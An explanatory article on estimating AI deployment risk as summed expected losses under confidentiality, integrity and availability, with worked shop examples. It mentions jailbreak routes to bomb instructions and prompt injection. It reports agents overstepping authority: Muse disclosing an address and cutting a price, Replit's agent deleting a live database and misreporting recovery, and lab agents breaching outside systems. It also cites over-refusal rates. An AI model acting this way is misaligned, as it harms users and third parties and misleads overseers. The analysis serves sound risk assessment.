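# Adding up the harms to confidentiality, integrity and availability from a language model's outputs

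## What is being added up?

A large language model is a program that generates text. Organisations now connect such programs to customer records, e-mail accounts, databases and payment systems, where bad text can cost money. To estimate how much, assessors borrow a method from information security. They list the harmful things the model could produce, estimate how often each will happen and what it will cost, multiply the two numbers, and add up the products. The total is usually expressed in money per year. No standard prescribes this procedure for language models. Security guidance and research papers contain several closely related proposals for it, and they differ over what to count and which unit to use.

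The assessment covers a deployment, which is a model together with its prompts, data sources, tools, permissions, users and human oversight. An output is anything the model produces, whether text for a person, data for another program or a call to a tool. An output is harmful if it causes a loss in a given deployment, and the loss is the cost of one occurrence.

Assessors draw up the list using the three classic properties of information security: confidentiality, integrity and availability (often abbreviated CIA, and here called the triad). An online shop, for example, might have a support assistant that reads customer records, answers questions in a chat window, and can place and change orders.

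- Confidentiality means that information reaches only those entitled to it. The assistant violates it by showing one customer's address to another.
- Integrity means that information and systems are correct, and that only those entitled to change them do so. The assistant violates it by writing the wrong quantity into an order.
- Availability means that those entitled to information and systems can use them when they need them. The assistant violates it by calling the stock database in an endless loop until the shop's website stalls.

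In a language model system, confidentiality, integrity and availability cover more than customer data. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) counts the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) and login credentials among the secrets. It includes the arguments the model passes to tools, the logs, and any memories the model stores between sessions under integrity. It lists "denial-of-wallet" attacks, which run up the operator's computing bill, under availability.

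### The basic formula

Number the harmful outputs on the list 1, 2, 3 and so on. Write f for the frequency of an output, the expected number of occurrences in a year, and L for its average loss per occurrence. Then

total risk = f₁ × L₁ + f₂ × L₂ + f₃ × L₃ + … = Σ fᵢ × Lᵢ

Each product is an expected loss, the average yearly loss that output would cause over many years. The sum of the products is the total risk figure.

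One output can damage more than one property, so the assessor may divide its loss into a confidentiality part C, an integrity part I and an availability part A, with L = C + I + A. The total then splits the same way:

total risk = Σ fᵢ × Cᵢ + Σ fᵢ × Iᵢ + Σ fᵢ × Aᵢ

This works only if every dollar of loss goes under exactly one heading.

Two invented outputs of the shop's assistant show why the frequencies matter.

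| Harmful output | Times a year | Loss each time | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong delivery date in a chat | 5,000 | $20 | $100,000 |
| Whole customer file e-mailed to a stranger | 0.05 (once in 20 years) | $400,000 | $20,000 |
| Sum | | $400,020 | $120,000 |

The $400,020 is what the shop would lose if each output happened exactly once. That is a measure of exposure, of how much there is to lose, and it makes a poor guide to risk. By loss alone the leaked file outweighs the wrong date 20,000 times over; by expected loss the wrong date is five times the larger problem. Suppose the shop installs a filter that stops four wrong dates in five. Its total risk drops from $120,000 to $40,000, and its exposure stays at $400,020. An assessor can also push exposure as high as they like by adding ever less likely disasters to the list. (Adding expected losses has a weakness of its own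 for a shop that one $400,000 bill would close, and other ways of combining losses exist.)

If $20,000 of the $400,000 comes from having to switch the assistant off for two days after the leak, the $120,000 divides into $19,000 for confidentiality, $100,000 for integrity and $1,000 for availability.

### Annualized loss expectancy

The formula is about fifty years old. In the US National Bureau of Standards' *Guidelines for Automatic Data Processing Physical Security and Risk Management* (1974), a handbook for federal computer centres, Robert Jacobson and two contributing authors advised managers to multiply each potential loss by the yearly probability of the threat behind it. They called the result the annual loss expectancy. Their worked example concerns power cuts at a centre with three urgent jobs. A delay of one hour costs $3,000, four hours $21,000, eight hours $67,000 and a full day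 $260,000, and the yearly probabilities of these delays are 0.75, 0.31, 0.10 and 0.09:

0.75 × $3,000 + 0.31 × $21,000 + 0.10 × $67,000 + 0.09 × $260,000 = $38,860 a year

The day-long cut is the least likely of the four and supplies $23,400 of the total, about 60 percent.

The handbook treats power failures as relatively easy to quantify and deliberate human acts as much harder. Its trial estimate for theft through tampered programs, in three jobs that paid out money, is $155,000 a year. It concedes that this may seem improbable and shows how further reviews of the assumptions might reduce it to $20,000, a nearly eightfold change based on judgement alone. The same difficulty probably applies to attacks on language models, which have more in common with program tampering than with power failures.

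Reed, in *Automatic Data Processing Risk Analysis*, an interim document from the same bureau in 1977, kept the term. The product then took a compact form in the National Bureau of Standards' *Guideline for Automatic Data Processing Risk Analysis* (1979), or FIPS 65 for short, which credits the procedure to Robert Courtney of IBM:

ALE = I × F

Here I is the estimated impact of an event in dollars, and F is its estimated frequency per year. An event that costs $100,000 and happens once in three years has an ALE of $100,000 × 1/3, or about $33,000, which is rounded to $30,000 in the guideline's table. ALE stands for both "annual loss exposure" and "annual loss expectancy" in the guideline. "Exposure" here already includes the frequency, unlike in the shop example. Security textbooks now usually use the term annualized loss expectancy, and write it as the single loss expectancy times the annual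 rate of occurrence.

The bureau rounded deliberately. It had analysts choose the impact from powers of ten ($10, $100, $1,000 and up) and the frequency from a matching scale that runs from once in 300 years to 100 times a day. If i and f are the positions on the two scales, the formula becomes ALE = 10^(i+f−3) / 3. The bureau considered estimates within an order of magnitude accurate enough in most cases, and saw no significant difference between a loss of $110,000 and one of $145,000. But rounding to the nearest power of ten can change a number by a factor of about three, so the product of two rounded numbers can be off by a factor of ten even if the original estimates were correct.

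FIPS 65 also linked the product to the triad. Its risk analysis starts from the claim that any harm in data processing, whatever the cause, takes the form of a loss of data integrity, data confidentiality or processing availability. The bureau doubted that a team could think of every damaging event, so it had its analysts work through the data files, which were finite in number.

Jacobson and his co-authors used a yearly figure because they wanted a safeguard to cost less per year than the expected loss it prevented, and managers could check this only if both amounts were in dollars per year.

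### Summing over users and conversations

A computer centre of the 1970s faced a list of threats that fitted on a page or two. A language model can produce almost any text, and what it does produce depends on who is typing and on everything typed so far. Burden, Cebrian and Hernandez-Orallo (2024), in *Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models*, put this dependence into the formula itself. For a model M they write

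Risk(M) = Σ P(U) · P(C | U, M) · P(o | C, U, M) · Harm(o)

where the sum runs over every combination of user U, conversation C and output o. P(U) is the probability of meeting a given type of user, such as someone who is after another customer's address. P(C | U, M) is the probability that this user, faced with this model, will hold conversation C. P(o | C, U, M) is the probability that the model will answer that conversation with output o; it usually lies somewhere between 0 and 1 because models choose their words partly at random. Harm(o) is a score for the damage, which the paper would take from established benchmarks or from expert annotators, so it need not be an amount of money.

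Multiplying the three probabilities and adding the results over all users and conversations gives the probability that a single conversation ends in output o. Multiplying that by the number of conversations in a year gives the frequency f in the basic formula. So if Harm(o) is in dollars, Risk(M) times the yearly number of conversations equals the total risk figure.

In an invented example, the shop's assistant holds 200,000 conversations a year, and each leak of another customer's address causes a $5,000 loss. One percent of users try to extract such data, 5 percent of those find a wording that could work, and such a wording succeeds 2 percent of the time. Attackers therefore cause a leak in 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.02 of conversations, or one in 100,000, which makes two leaks and $10,000 a year. The other 99 percent of users are ordinary customers. If one in a thousand of them happens to ask a question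 that could cause the same leak, and it also does so 2 percent of the time, they add 0.99 × 0.001 × 0.02 × 200,000, or about four leaks and $19,800 a year, about twice the loss from attackers.

Burden and colleagues call it "practically infeasible" to estimate these distributions accurately and compute the sum, and they give four reasons.

1. The space of users, conversations, outputs and levels of harm is vast and often undefined, and users who seek no harm may cause it anyway.
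2. Representative data for each distribution are hard to get and may be biased.
3. The factors depend on one another in complex ways that may change over time.
4. The computation grows exponentially with the number of possible conversations and outputs.

These obstacles are not equally serious. The computational one matters only if an assessor wants to evaluate every term. The number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or word fragments) allows about 10^470 different texts of 100 tokens. An assessor can instead estimate expected harm from a random sample of real conversations. The precision of that estimate depends on the size of the sample and on how uneven the losses are, and a leak that occurs once in 100,000 conversations will be missing from most samples of a thousand.

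An operator's logs record how people used the last version of the assistant, but the people who matter most for the sum have reasons to behave differently once a weakness becomes public. In the invented example, if someone posted a working wording on a forum, the 5 percent could rise to 80 percent overnight, and attackers' leaks from two a year to 32, without any change to the model.

Instead of considering every possible output separately, an assessor can list kinds of output, such as "reveals another customer's address", and give each kind one frequency and one average loss. The sum is then short enough to do by hand, but it omits any kind of output that nobody thought to list.

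Burden and colleagues measure how much effort a user must put in to obtain a harmful output, instead of computing the sum. They use the length of the user's messages and their complexity, roughly how much information the messages contain, which they estimate from how well another language model predicts them. They illustrate this with three conversations that all end in bomb-making instructions, one using a long film plot, one a short cipher and one a two-step plea for help. The cipher is the shortest, but the plea is the least complex, scoring 115 against 134 for the cipher and 352 for the film plot when LLaMA-2 is used for the estimate. The authors worry most about the plea, since anyone could stumble on it. Effort affects P(C | U, M), the chance that someone finds the route. It doesn't measure how many people will try or how much harm each success will do, so it can help estimate a frequency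 but cannot replace the sum.

### Sums over attacks and vulnerabilities

Security researchers more often start from the attack. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, a doctoral thesis, defines risk in two ways. In the chapter on threats, the risk from a type of attack is a sum over the vulnerabilities that the attack can exploit:

Risk(attack) = Σ P(exploit of vulnerability v) × ImpactValue(v)

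In the chapter on metrics it is a single product:

Risk(attack) = P(success of the attack) × Severity

In both cases the probability can come from an attack success rate, the share of test attempts in which an attack produced the output it aimed for. The two definitions give the same answer only if the severity in the single product is the average impact of a successful attempt. Suppose a malicious prompt gets the shop's assistant to reveal its system prompt in 50 percent of attempts, with an impact of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and to e-mail out a customer record in 10 percent, with an impact of 0.9. The sum over vulnerabilities is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.19. If no attempt achieves both, the attack succeeds 60 percent of the time, and the single product equals 0.19 only when the severity is the average impact, about 0.32. An assessor who enters the worst case, 0.9, gets 0.54. For an attack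 that can end in several ways, the sum is safer because it multiplies each probability by its own impact.

Neither version yields an expected loss per year. The success rate is a share of attempts, and the number of attempts enters only when Maloyan totals the risk over several attacks, through a weight that might reflect an attack's frequency or the presumed motives of attackers. The impact values can come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, an industry scale for the severity of software flaws, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The 0.19 is therefore an index without a unit. To convert it into money, the shop would need figures for the attempts per year and the loss from each outcome. With, say, 300 attempts a year, $100 lost for each revealed prompt and $5,000 for each record sent out, the expected annual loss would be 300 × (0.5 × $100 + 0.1 × $5,000) = $165,000. The revealed prompt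 accounts for slightly more than half of the risk on the index but only one eleventh in dollars, because the record's impact value on the 0-to-1 scale is only four and a half times the prompt's, while its dollar loss is fifty times as large.

### Why the unit is the deployment

Burden and colleagues write their risk as a property of the model M, but the first factor in their sum, P(U), depends on who has access, which the operator decides. P(U) is different for a company that offers a model only to its own accountants than for one that puts the same model on a public website. The loss also varies with deployment, because it depends on what the model is connected to.

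Hashemi Natanzi and Tang make this explicit by describing a deployment in six parts.

| Part | In the shop's assistant |
|---|---|
| The model or models | A model rented from a provider |
| The pipeline that builds prompts and context | The system prompt, plus the customer's recent orders |
| Accessible data sources | Customer records, stock database, help pages |
| Tools and external interfaces | E-mail, order system |
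| Authority delegated to the system | May change orders up to $100 |
| Human oversight and incident response | A clerk reviews larger changes |

Two deployments can share the first row and differ in the other five. For this reason, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang warn against ranking weaknesses by attack success rate alone. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to break its safety rules, may often work against an isolated chatbot but do little damage. Instructions hidden in a document may work less often against an assistant that can read private files and send e-mail, but do far more damage. Their score combines exposure, attacker feasibility, impact, maturity of defences and observability, but they don't specify the function, so the score can guide priorities between deployments but can't give a total in money.

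Even the harm from a single output depends on the surrounding system. Red Hat, the open-source software company, distinguishes the model from the "LLM system", the software built around it. It says a vulnerability arises in the system, when the system uses an output in a way that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. In its example, a model writes faulty code to draw a diagram. The fault becomes a security problem if the system compiles and runs the code directly. Using a sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted code, reduces that risk.

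The same model producing the same output equally often can cause very different losses in different deployments. Suppose a model writes a database command that would delete a month of orders, and does so ten times a year. In one deployment, the command appears on the screen of a programmer who spots the error each time, at a cost of $30 in working time, or $300 a year. In a second, software runs the command on the live database, and each repair costs $20,000, or $200,000 a year. In a third, a human approver catches nine in ten of these commands before the software runs them, at a cost of $30 per catch, and the expected loss is $20,270 a year.

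A total risk figure therefore applies only to one configuration at one time. In 1979 the National Bureau of Standards told agencies to repeat the analysis periodically to keep up with changes in mission, facilities and equipment. In a language model deployment, the changes can be as small as an edited system prompt, a new model version from the provider, or a higher limit on the orders that the assistant may change without a clerk.

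## How are harmful outputs listed under confidentiality, integrity and availability?

To list harmful outputs, an assessor identifies what the deployment could damage, then asks how an output might damage it. Each answer becomes a row describing a kind of output.

### Kinds of output

Giving each individual text its own row works poorly. The shop's assistant could reveal an address in a sentence, in a table, in French, or piece by piece over several messages, and the damage would be much the same each time. The exact wording may also never occur again, so nobody could estimate its frequency.

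A model's answers are also partly random, and changes in the underlying infrastructure alter them too, as Maloyan points out, so a weakness may show itself only now and then. A tester who asks once and gets a harmless reply has learned little about the next reply. For exploitable code, Maloyan writes the risk as the probability that an output falls anywhere in a set:

P(f(x) ∈ Y)

Here f(x) is the model's output for input x, and Y is the set of all malicious outputs. Each row in the list is also a set of outputs, and the assessor describes each set by the harm its outputs do.

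In practice, two outputs can share a row if they do similar damage and the same logs or tests could show how often they occur. *HarmProfile* (2026), a study of harmful text from leading models, uses 15 categories, including privacy, fraud and deception, cyber offence, and high-stakes advice, and 57 subcategories. Topics like these are too wide for adding up losses. "Privacy" would cover both a single leaked address and a leak of the whole customer file, and an average over the two would depend mostly on a guess about the proportion of each. Separate rows for leaks in French and leaks in English would be too narrow, because the damage is the same.

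Rows must not overlap, or the sum will count some losses twice. *A Security Risk Taxonomy for Prompt-Based Interaction With Large Language Models* (Derner, Batistič and colleagues, 2024) aims for categories that are mutually exclusive and comprehensive. Careful wording can prevent overlap, but covering every risk is much harder. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (2025), a paper on the side effects of defences, calls the space of possible risks "not exhaustively enumerable".

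Rows often overlap because the list mixes causes with outputs. Suppose one row covers a cause, prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model reads, and another covers an output, unwarranted refunds. A refund that an attacker obtains through planted instructions belongs in both rows. It is safer for every row to describe an output, and to use the causes later to estimate how often each output occurs.

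*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives an example from insurance. A claims officer asks an assistant whether a policy covers water damage from a burst water heater. The answer may be wrong because the search never fetched the exclusion clause, or because the model had the clause and still wrote something false. The list needs only one row for both faults, even though they need different repairs, because the officer reads the same wrong answer and the insurer suffers the same loss.

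### From assets to rows

The procedure has four steps.

1. List the assets, meaning anything of value that an output could damage. Records, money, the service itself and the operator's reputation all count, and so does anything that the assistant's tools can reach.
2. Ask three questions of each asset. How could an output disclose it to someone who isn't entitled to it? How could an output make it wrong, or change it without authority? How could an output stop people from using it?
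3. For each answer, trace the route from the output to the damage.
4. Merge answers that do similar damage, and word the rows so that each event fits only one.

An output can lead to harm in three ways. In the first, a person reads the output and acts on it. For example, the claims officer reads the assistant's answer and writes "not covered" on the file, and the customer's claim then depends on that answer.

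In the second case, a program parses the output. *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, from OWASP, which publishes software security guidance, treats this separately from people's overreliance on a model's output. In one of its hypothetical scenarios, a web application displays a model's answer without cleaning it first. The answer contains JavaScript, which the reader's browser runs, possibly without the reader noticing anything wrong.

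In the third case, a tool acts on the output by sending an e-mail, paying money or changing a record. The tool has usually acted by the time anyone reads the output.

The route from an output to a harm shows where someone could still stop the harm. A person may notice a mistake, but a program catches only what its programmers told it to check for. A tool is limited mainly by the permissions the operator gave it and any approval step before it acts.

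For the tool route, the list of permissions is a good place to start. Maloyan measures excess permission as

E = (permissions beyond the necessary minimum) / (all permissions)

Suppose the shop's assistant needs three permissions to do its job, but runs under an employee's account that has twelve. Then E = 9/12 = 0.75. Each of the nine spare permissions could add a row that someone looking only at the assistant's intended job would miss. According to Darapaneni and colleagues, the excess usually arises because developers grant broad access for convenience while prototyping and never withdraw it. The ratio doesn't measure the size of the risk, because it counts permission to delete the order database the same as permission to read the opening hours.

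#### Who suffers the damage

Derner and colleagues cross the triad with the target of an attack, which can be the user, the model or a third party.

| Target | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Eavesdropping on the conversation | Altering prompts or responses on their way | Blocking prompts or responses; altering a prompt so that the answer becomes uselessly long |
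| The model | Copying the model; inferring its training data; extracting information it should withhold | Prompt injection; feeding false data into future training | Prompts that need unusually heavy computation |
| A third party | Malicious text or code | Malicious text or code | Malicious text or code |

The last row is the most useful one for an assessor, because an inventory of the operator's own property would miss the harms in it. The paper's example is a phishing e-mail that ChatGPT was prompted to write, which announced a pay rise and asked employees to open an attached spreadsheet. The victims of such an e-mail may have no connection to the chatbot or its operator.

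Some of the attacks in the taxonomy don't belong in a list of harmful outputs. An eavesdropper can steal an answer the model was right to give, and someone who alters a response on its way to the user does the damage after the model has produced it. The taxonomy also covers only attacks, but ordinary customers can trigger the same harmful outputs by accident, and a row that describes the output covers both attacks and accidents.

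Leaks of stored conversations don't belong in the sum over outputs, even though the leaked logs contain outputs. Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* describes how 302.ai, a company that resells access to many models, left a storage folder open to the public. The folder held more than 144,000 chat logs, some of them from a manufacturer's customer-support chatbot. The open folder caused the harm, which would have been the same if every answer had been faultless. The sum should also exclude disclosures through inputs, such as when Samsung engineers pasted confidential source code into a public chatbot in 2023. An operator should count both kinds of loss elsewhere.

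#### The triad for generated information

Darapaneni and colleagues restate confidentiality, integrity and availability for systems that generate information. They find nine dimensions in which these systems need controls that classical security lacked. Some of the nine are harmful outputs and others are causes, so they enter the list in different ways.

| Dimension | What is new about it | Place in the list |
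|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality: training corpus | Users can extract training text from the model | A row |
| Confidentiality: system prompt, inputs and outputs | Users can read the prompt; the provider's computers handle every exchange | A row for the prompt; the provider's handling is a separate matter |
| Confidentiality: the model as a channel | Outputs can leak whatever the input, corpus or memory held | Rows for documents and other users' data |
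| Integrity: model | Inspection can't find a hidden backdoor | A cause |
| Integrity: output | Fabrication is a normal failure and needs no attacker | A row |
| Integrity: provenance | The chain from training data to output is long | Help in tracing causes |
| Integrity: semantic | Behaviour varies with language and phrasing | A cause, stronger in some languages |
| Availability: computing power | It is scarce, and one request can use a great deal of it | A row |
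| Availability: degradation | Quality drops silently, and staff may have no manual fallback | A row |

### Confidentiality

Most disclosures come from something the model was trained on or given, so a good way to list them is by source: training data, retrieved documents, other users' data and the system prompt.

Training data can contain details of people who have never used the system. In March 2026 a stranger wrote to Daniel Abraham, a software engineer in Israel, asking for help with an account at Paybox, a payment app. Google's chatbot Gemini had given the stranger Abraham's private number as Paybox's WhatsApp support line. Abraham has never worked there, and Paybox offers no support on WhatsApp. Experts suspect the cause is personal data in the training material, though the exact mechanism is hard to establish, according to Guo's *Klepetalniki razkrivajo zasebne telefonske številke*,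 the Slovene version of her MIT Technology Review article on chatbots that reveal phone numbers.

The number belonged to a real person, not to Paybox as the answer claimed, so the answer breached both confidentiality and integrity. *Risks*, Google's guide to threats against AI systems, makes a similar distinction for details that a model infers about people. It classifies an inferred detail as a privacy incident if it is true, even when the model made it up, and as a factuality issue if it is false, so a filter that has only the text can't tell which applies.

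Retrieved documents are those the system fetches to answer a question. In January 2026 Microsoft found that Copilot Chat, the assistant in its office software, was processing e-mails that users had labelled confidential. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that a code error let the assistant pick up messages from the sent and draft folders despite the label. Microsoft began rolling out a fix in early February.

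Whether this was a disclosure depends on who saw the summaries. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026), an incident-database entry with an AI-generated summary, records it as a privacy breach. Microsoft considered the error a "non-issue", according to CPO Magazine. If only the person who wrote the e-mail reads the summary, nobody has learned anything new, but the software has still broken the organisation's rule about what the assistant may process. If a colleague with access to the same mailbox reads it, the loss of confidentiality could be serious. A row for such cases should name the recipient as well as the document.

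Anything the system keeps between conversations can expose one user's data to another. Darapaneni and colleagues mention the semantic cache, which stores earlier answers and reuses them when someone asks a similar question. This saves money on questions about opening hours, but a shop's customer who asks "Where is my parcel?" could receive the answer meant for the last person who asked.

An assistant may also disclose its own user's data during a task. Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Muse Said He Was Home* describes how Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's agent Muse handle messages from buyers for a used keyboard. Muse accepted an offer and, without Robb's knowledge, sent the buyer his address, which he had entered as the pickup location. Robb then told the agent to stop sharing it and tested the instruction with friends, and by his account the address went out again. An inventory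 of secret documents would not reveal this kind of breach, because a buyer does need the address at some point and the problem was when Muse shared it.

Darapaneni and colleagues assume that anyone who tries hard enough can read a system prompt, and conclude that nothing critical to security should depend on keeping it secret. The loss from a revealed prompt is small if the operator follows that advice, but if the prompt contains a password, the loss includes whatever the password protects.

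The checklist can still miss information that nobody has marked as secret. Derner and colleagues distinguish information that developers have told a model to withhold from sensitive information left unprotected, often because the model doesn't recognise it as sensitive. In one of their tests, ChatGPT listed the IT systems that a particular bank uses. An attacker could use such a list to plan a break-in.

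### Integrity

A false statement causes a loss when someone relies on it. In the American court case *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed a brief with six citations that a chatbot had invented. If they had looked up the cases first, they would have lost only a few minutes. The row is therefore "false statement relied upon", which happens less often than false statements overall.

Readers can't always tell that an output needs checking. When the keyboard's buyer wrote that he was outside the apartment building, Muse answered "Yep I'm here!" from Robb's account, although Robb was out. The buyer had no reason to suspect that software had written the message.

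Defective code can do damage when a programmer copies it into a product, a program runs it directly, or a tool installs it. In one of OWASP's examples, a model writes a database query that lets an outsider insert commands. In another, a model recommends a software package that doesn't exist, and a developer who looks for it downloads malware that someone has published under that name.

People also write faulty code, so the assessor needs to compare the flaws that occur with and without the model. Derner and colleagues cite an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues in which programmers who had a language model's help introduced only about 10 percent more security flaws into C code than programmers who didn't. If the programmers would otherwise have written the code unaided, only the extra flaws count as a result of the deployment. The experiment predates today's models and tested code that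 people wrote with assistance, so it is weak evidence about agents that write and run code by themselves.

The third mechanism is unauthorized changes made through tools. Muse agreed to a lower price for the keyboard, and Robb says he never authorized it to. No attacker was involved, but Google's guide puts such accidents under the same heading, "rogue actions", as cases in which someone manipulates the model into acting. This grouping suits the list because an unwarranted payment costs the operator the same amount whatever led to it.

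Researchers disagree over whether misuse belongs under integrity. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to language model systems, puts it there, on the grounds that a jailbreak can change how a model responds to users even if the model's files stay the same. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology treats misuse as a separate category. Researchers also disagree over leaks between users. Many would list these under confidentiality, but Hashemi Natanzi and Tang put them under a separate heading for privacy.

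The choice of heading for each kind of output affects the subtotals but not the total, as long as each kind is listed only once. If one assessor lists phishing e-mails under integrity and another lists them elsewhere, their integrity subtotals can't be compared.

### Availability

An output can make a service unavailable by using up the service's resources. A single request may lead to a very long answer, an expensive search or a chain of tool calls in which each result prompts another call. Darapaneni and colleagues warn that a deployed assistant can exhaust its budget in days this way. Other users then face a slow service or none at all. If the operator pays for extra capacity, the service stays up but the operator loses money.

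Malformed output can stop a program that depends on it. Suppose the shop's order software expects only an order number, and the assistant writes "Sure! The order number is 4471." The program may reject this or crash. Well-formed output can also stop a program, as in another of OWASP's hypothetical scenarios, where a model passes its response unchecked to an extension with administrative functions and the extension shuts down for maintenance.

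In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his project's live database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. The agent also told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he did. The deletion was an unauthorized change that made the data unavailable, and the false statement could have prolonged the outage. An assessor would enter the episode as one event because it had one total cost.

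Refusing a legitimate request is a small loss of availability for one user. A shop's assistant might decline to discuss a kitchen knife because a safety filter mistakes the question for a threat. Controls against other harmful outputs tend to make such refusals more common. In a simulation by Darapaneni and colleagues, filters on inputs and outputs wrongly block 4.9 percent of legitimate requests. The simulation's parameters are illustrative, so this figure does not measure any product. A list of harms needs a row for these refusals because, without one, a filter that blocked every request would appear to remove all risk without doing any harm.

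A conventional program under too much load tends to slow down or fail, but a language model system may keep answering by switching to a smaller model or skipping the search for relevant documents. This silent degradation is harder to notice because monitoring shows a working service while customers get worse answers. Darapaneni and colleagues observe that an availability incident then looks like a quality incident.

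Wrong answers given after a service switches to a smaller model can be counted under either availability or integrity, but not both. If the list already has a row for false statements that people rely on, it's simplest to count them all there and treat the switch as a cause. The degradation row then holds only the remaining losses, such as the time customers waste on vague answers.

### Other people's assets

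In 2026 several laboratories disclosed that their agents had reached the systems of outside organisations. In June an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending gained access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. According to the company's notification to the government, quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The first two actions breached confidentiality, and the third breached integrity even though the test file did no known damage.

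OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or credentials, or deleted anything. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also said there was no evidence of a broader compromise. The government still set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review. If OpenAI's account is right, the response probably cost more than the damage to the files.

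Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes harm to three organisations. In one incident, a model obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, a model published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems before the package registry removed it. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used the company's credentials to reach more of the company's infrastructure. In the third, a model compromised a company's internet-facing application.

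These agents were all running in the laboratories' own research or testing programmes, without the usual safeguards of public products, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often a shop's assistant would do anything similar. They still matter for the list of assets, because the model that published the package did not know that the security company existed, and an inventory of the laboratory's own property would not have included the company's credentials. An assessor can't name every possible victim, but can list what the tools can reach, such as customers' mailboxes, a courier's booking system or the open internet.

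Outsiders may not report the harm. When Anthropic published its account, it had contacted two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The operator's records of what its agent did may be the only evidence.

The assessor also has to decide whose losses count. The total could include all the harm to outsiders, or only what the operator would have to pay in compensation, legal fees and its own repairs. Either rule is legitimate, but a total that used different rules for different rows would combine unlike amounts.

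### Five rows for an online shop

Suppose the shop changes its assistant's role so that the assistant can no longer place or change orders, but can read order records, answer questions, send e-mails and issue refunds. The shop starts with four assets and asks the three questions about each.

| Asset | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order records | One customer sees another's order; many records leak at once | None: the assistant can't change them | None: the assistant can't delete them |
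| What the shop tells customers about refunds | None: the policy is public | The assistant states the wrong policy | The assistant refuses to explain the policy |
| The shop's money | None | The assistant pays an unwarranted refund | The assistant refuses a refund that is due |
| The support service | The assistant reveals its system prompt | Its answers get worse under heavy load | The service stops |

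The empty cells are useful too. Under the old configuration, the first line would have included wrong quantities and lost orders. If the shop restores the permission to change orders, it must put those rows back.

To keep the example small, the shop leaves out the refusals, the system prompt and the slow decline in quality, and keeps five rows. (A real assessment would need a reason for each omission. It would also need a place for harms such as an insult to a customer, which fits none of the three columns.)

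| Harmful output | Property | Usual route |
|---|---|---|
| Shows one customer's order to another | Confidentiality | A person reads it |
| States a wrong refund policy | Integrity | A person reads it |
| Issues an unwarranted refund | Integrity | A tool acts on it |
| Stops the service for an hour | Availability | A program parses it |
| Leaks customer records in bulk | Confidentiality and availability | A tool acts on it |

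Some events still don't fit clearly into one row. If the assistant sends out forty customers' orders, that is more than one order but less than the whole file. The shop could use the first row for a single customer's order and the last row for anything larger. The rows on refunds also overlap, because the assistant may wrongly tell a customer that worn shoes qualify for a refund and then pay it. The shop could count every payment by the tool under unwarranted refunds and keep the row on wrong policy for other losses, such as the staff time spent on a customer who was promised money and didn't get it.

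An hour without service also counts only if an output caused it, for example when a malformed reply crashes the chat program. An hour without service because of a power cut at the model's provider is a loss to the shop, but it doesn't count because no output caused it.

The bulk leak belongs under both confidentiality and availability, because strangers can read the records and customers have no support while the shop keeps the assistant off to investigate. As with the customer file in the first example, the shop should keep a single row and divide the loss between the two properties, so that its total includes each leak only once. That row includes the hours of shutdown after a leak, so the shop must leave them out of the hours without service in the row above.

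## Which harms fall outside the three categories?

An insult to a customer reveals no secret, alters no record and leaves the service running, so it falls outside all three categories. So do some biased answers, help with a crime against a stranger, and encouragement of self-harm. Integrity is the easiest of the three to widen to cover such outputs, because "correct" can mean many things.

### Widening integrity

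Suppose a customer asks where a parcel is, and the assistant gives the right date but adds that only an idiot would ask twice. The date is accurate, and "idiot" is hardly a claim the shop could check. The insult violates integrity only if integrity means that the system behaves as its operator intended. But the operator didn't intend the assistant to leak addresses or stall the website either, so under this definition those harms would also be integrity violations, and an assessor could no longer divide a loss among the three properties. Whether an insult counts as a harm would also depend on the operator's wishes. If a company instructs its chatbot to mock people, the mockery doesn't violate integrity, however much it upsets them.

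If a biased answer is false, integrity already covers it. Bias that appears only across many answers is harder to classify. Suppose a shop lets its assistant give a $10 voucher to customers who complain, and the assistant gives one to 30 percent of complainants with local names and 15 percent of those with foreign names, although their complaints are alike. Each refusal is within the shop's policy and no single conversation contains an error, so a reviewer who reads the conversations one at a time won't find the bias. To call this a loss of integrity, an assessor has to apply the term to a whole set of outputs and decide what the rates should have been.

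When a model helps with a crime, accuracy makes the harm worse, because a convincing phishing e-mail or a working method for opening a neighbour's lock is what the user asked for. An assessor can count a password stolen through the phishing e-mail as lost confidentiality on the victim's computer, but the burglary damages no information, so it fits none of the three categories. The assessor could instead count the damage to the model, whose safety rules the user has bypassed. *LLM in the Middle* puts jailbreaks under integrity for roughly this reason. However, this method counts broken rules, so a model with no rule against burglary advice would add nothing to the total even if its advice led to the same burglary.

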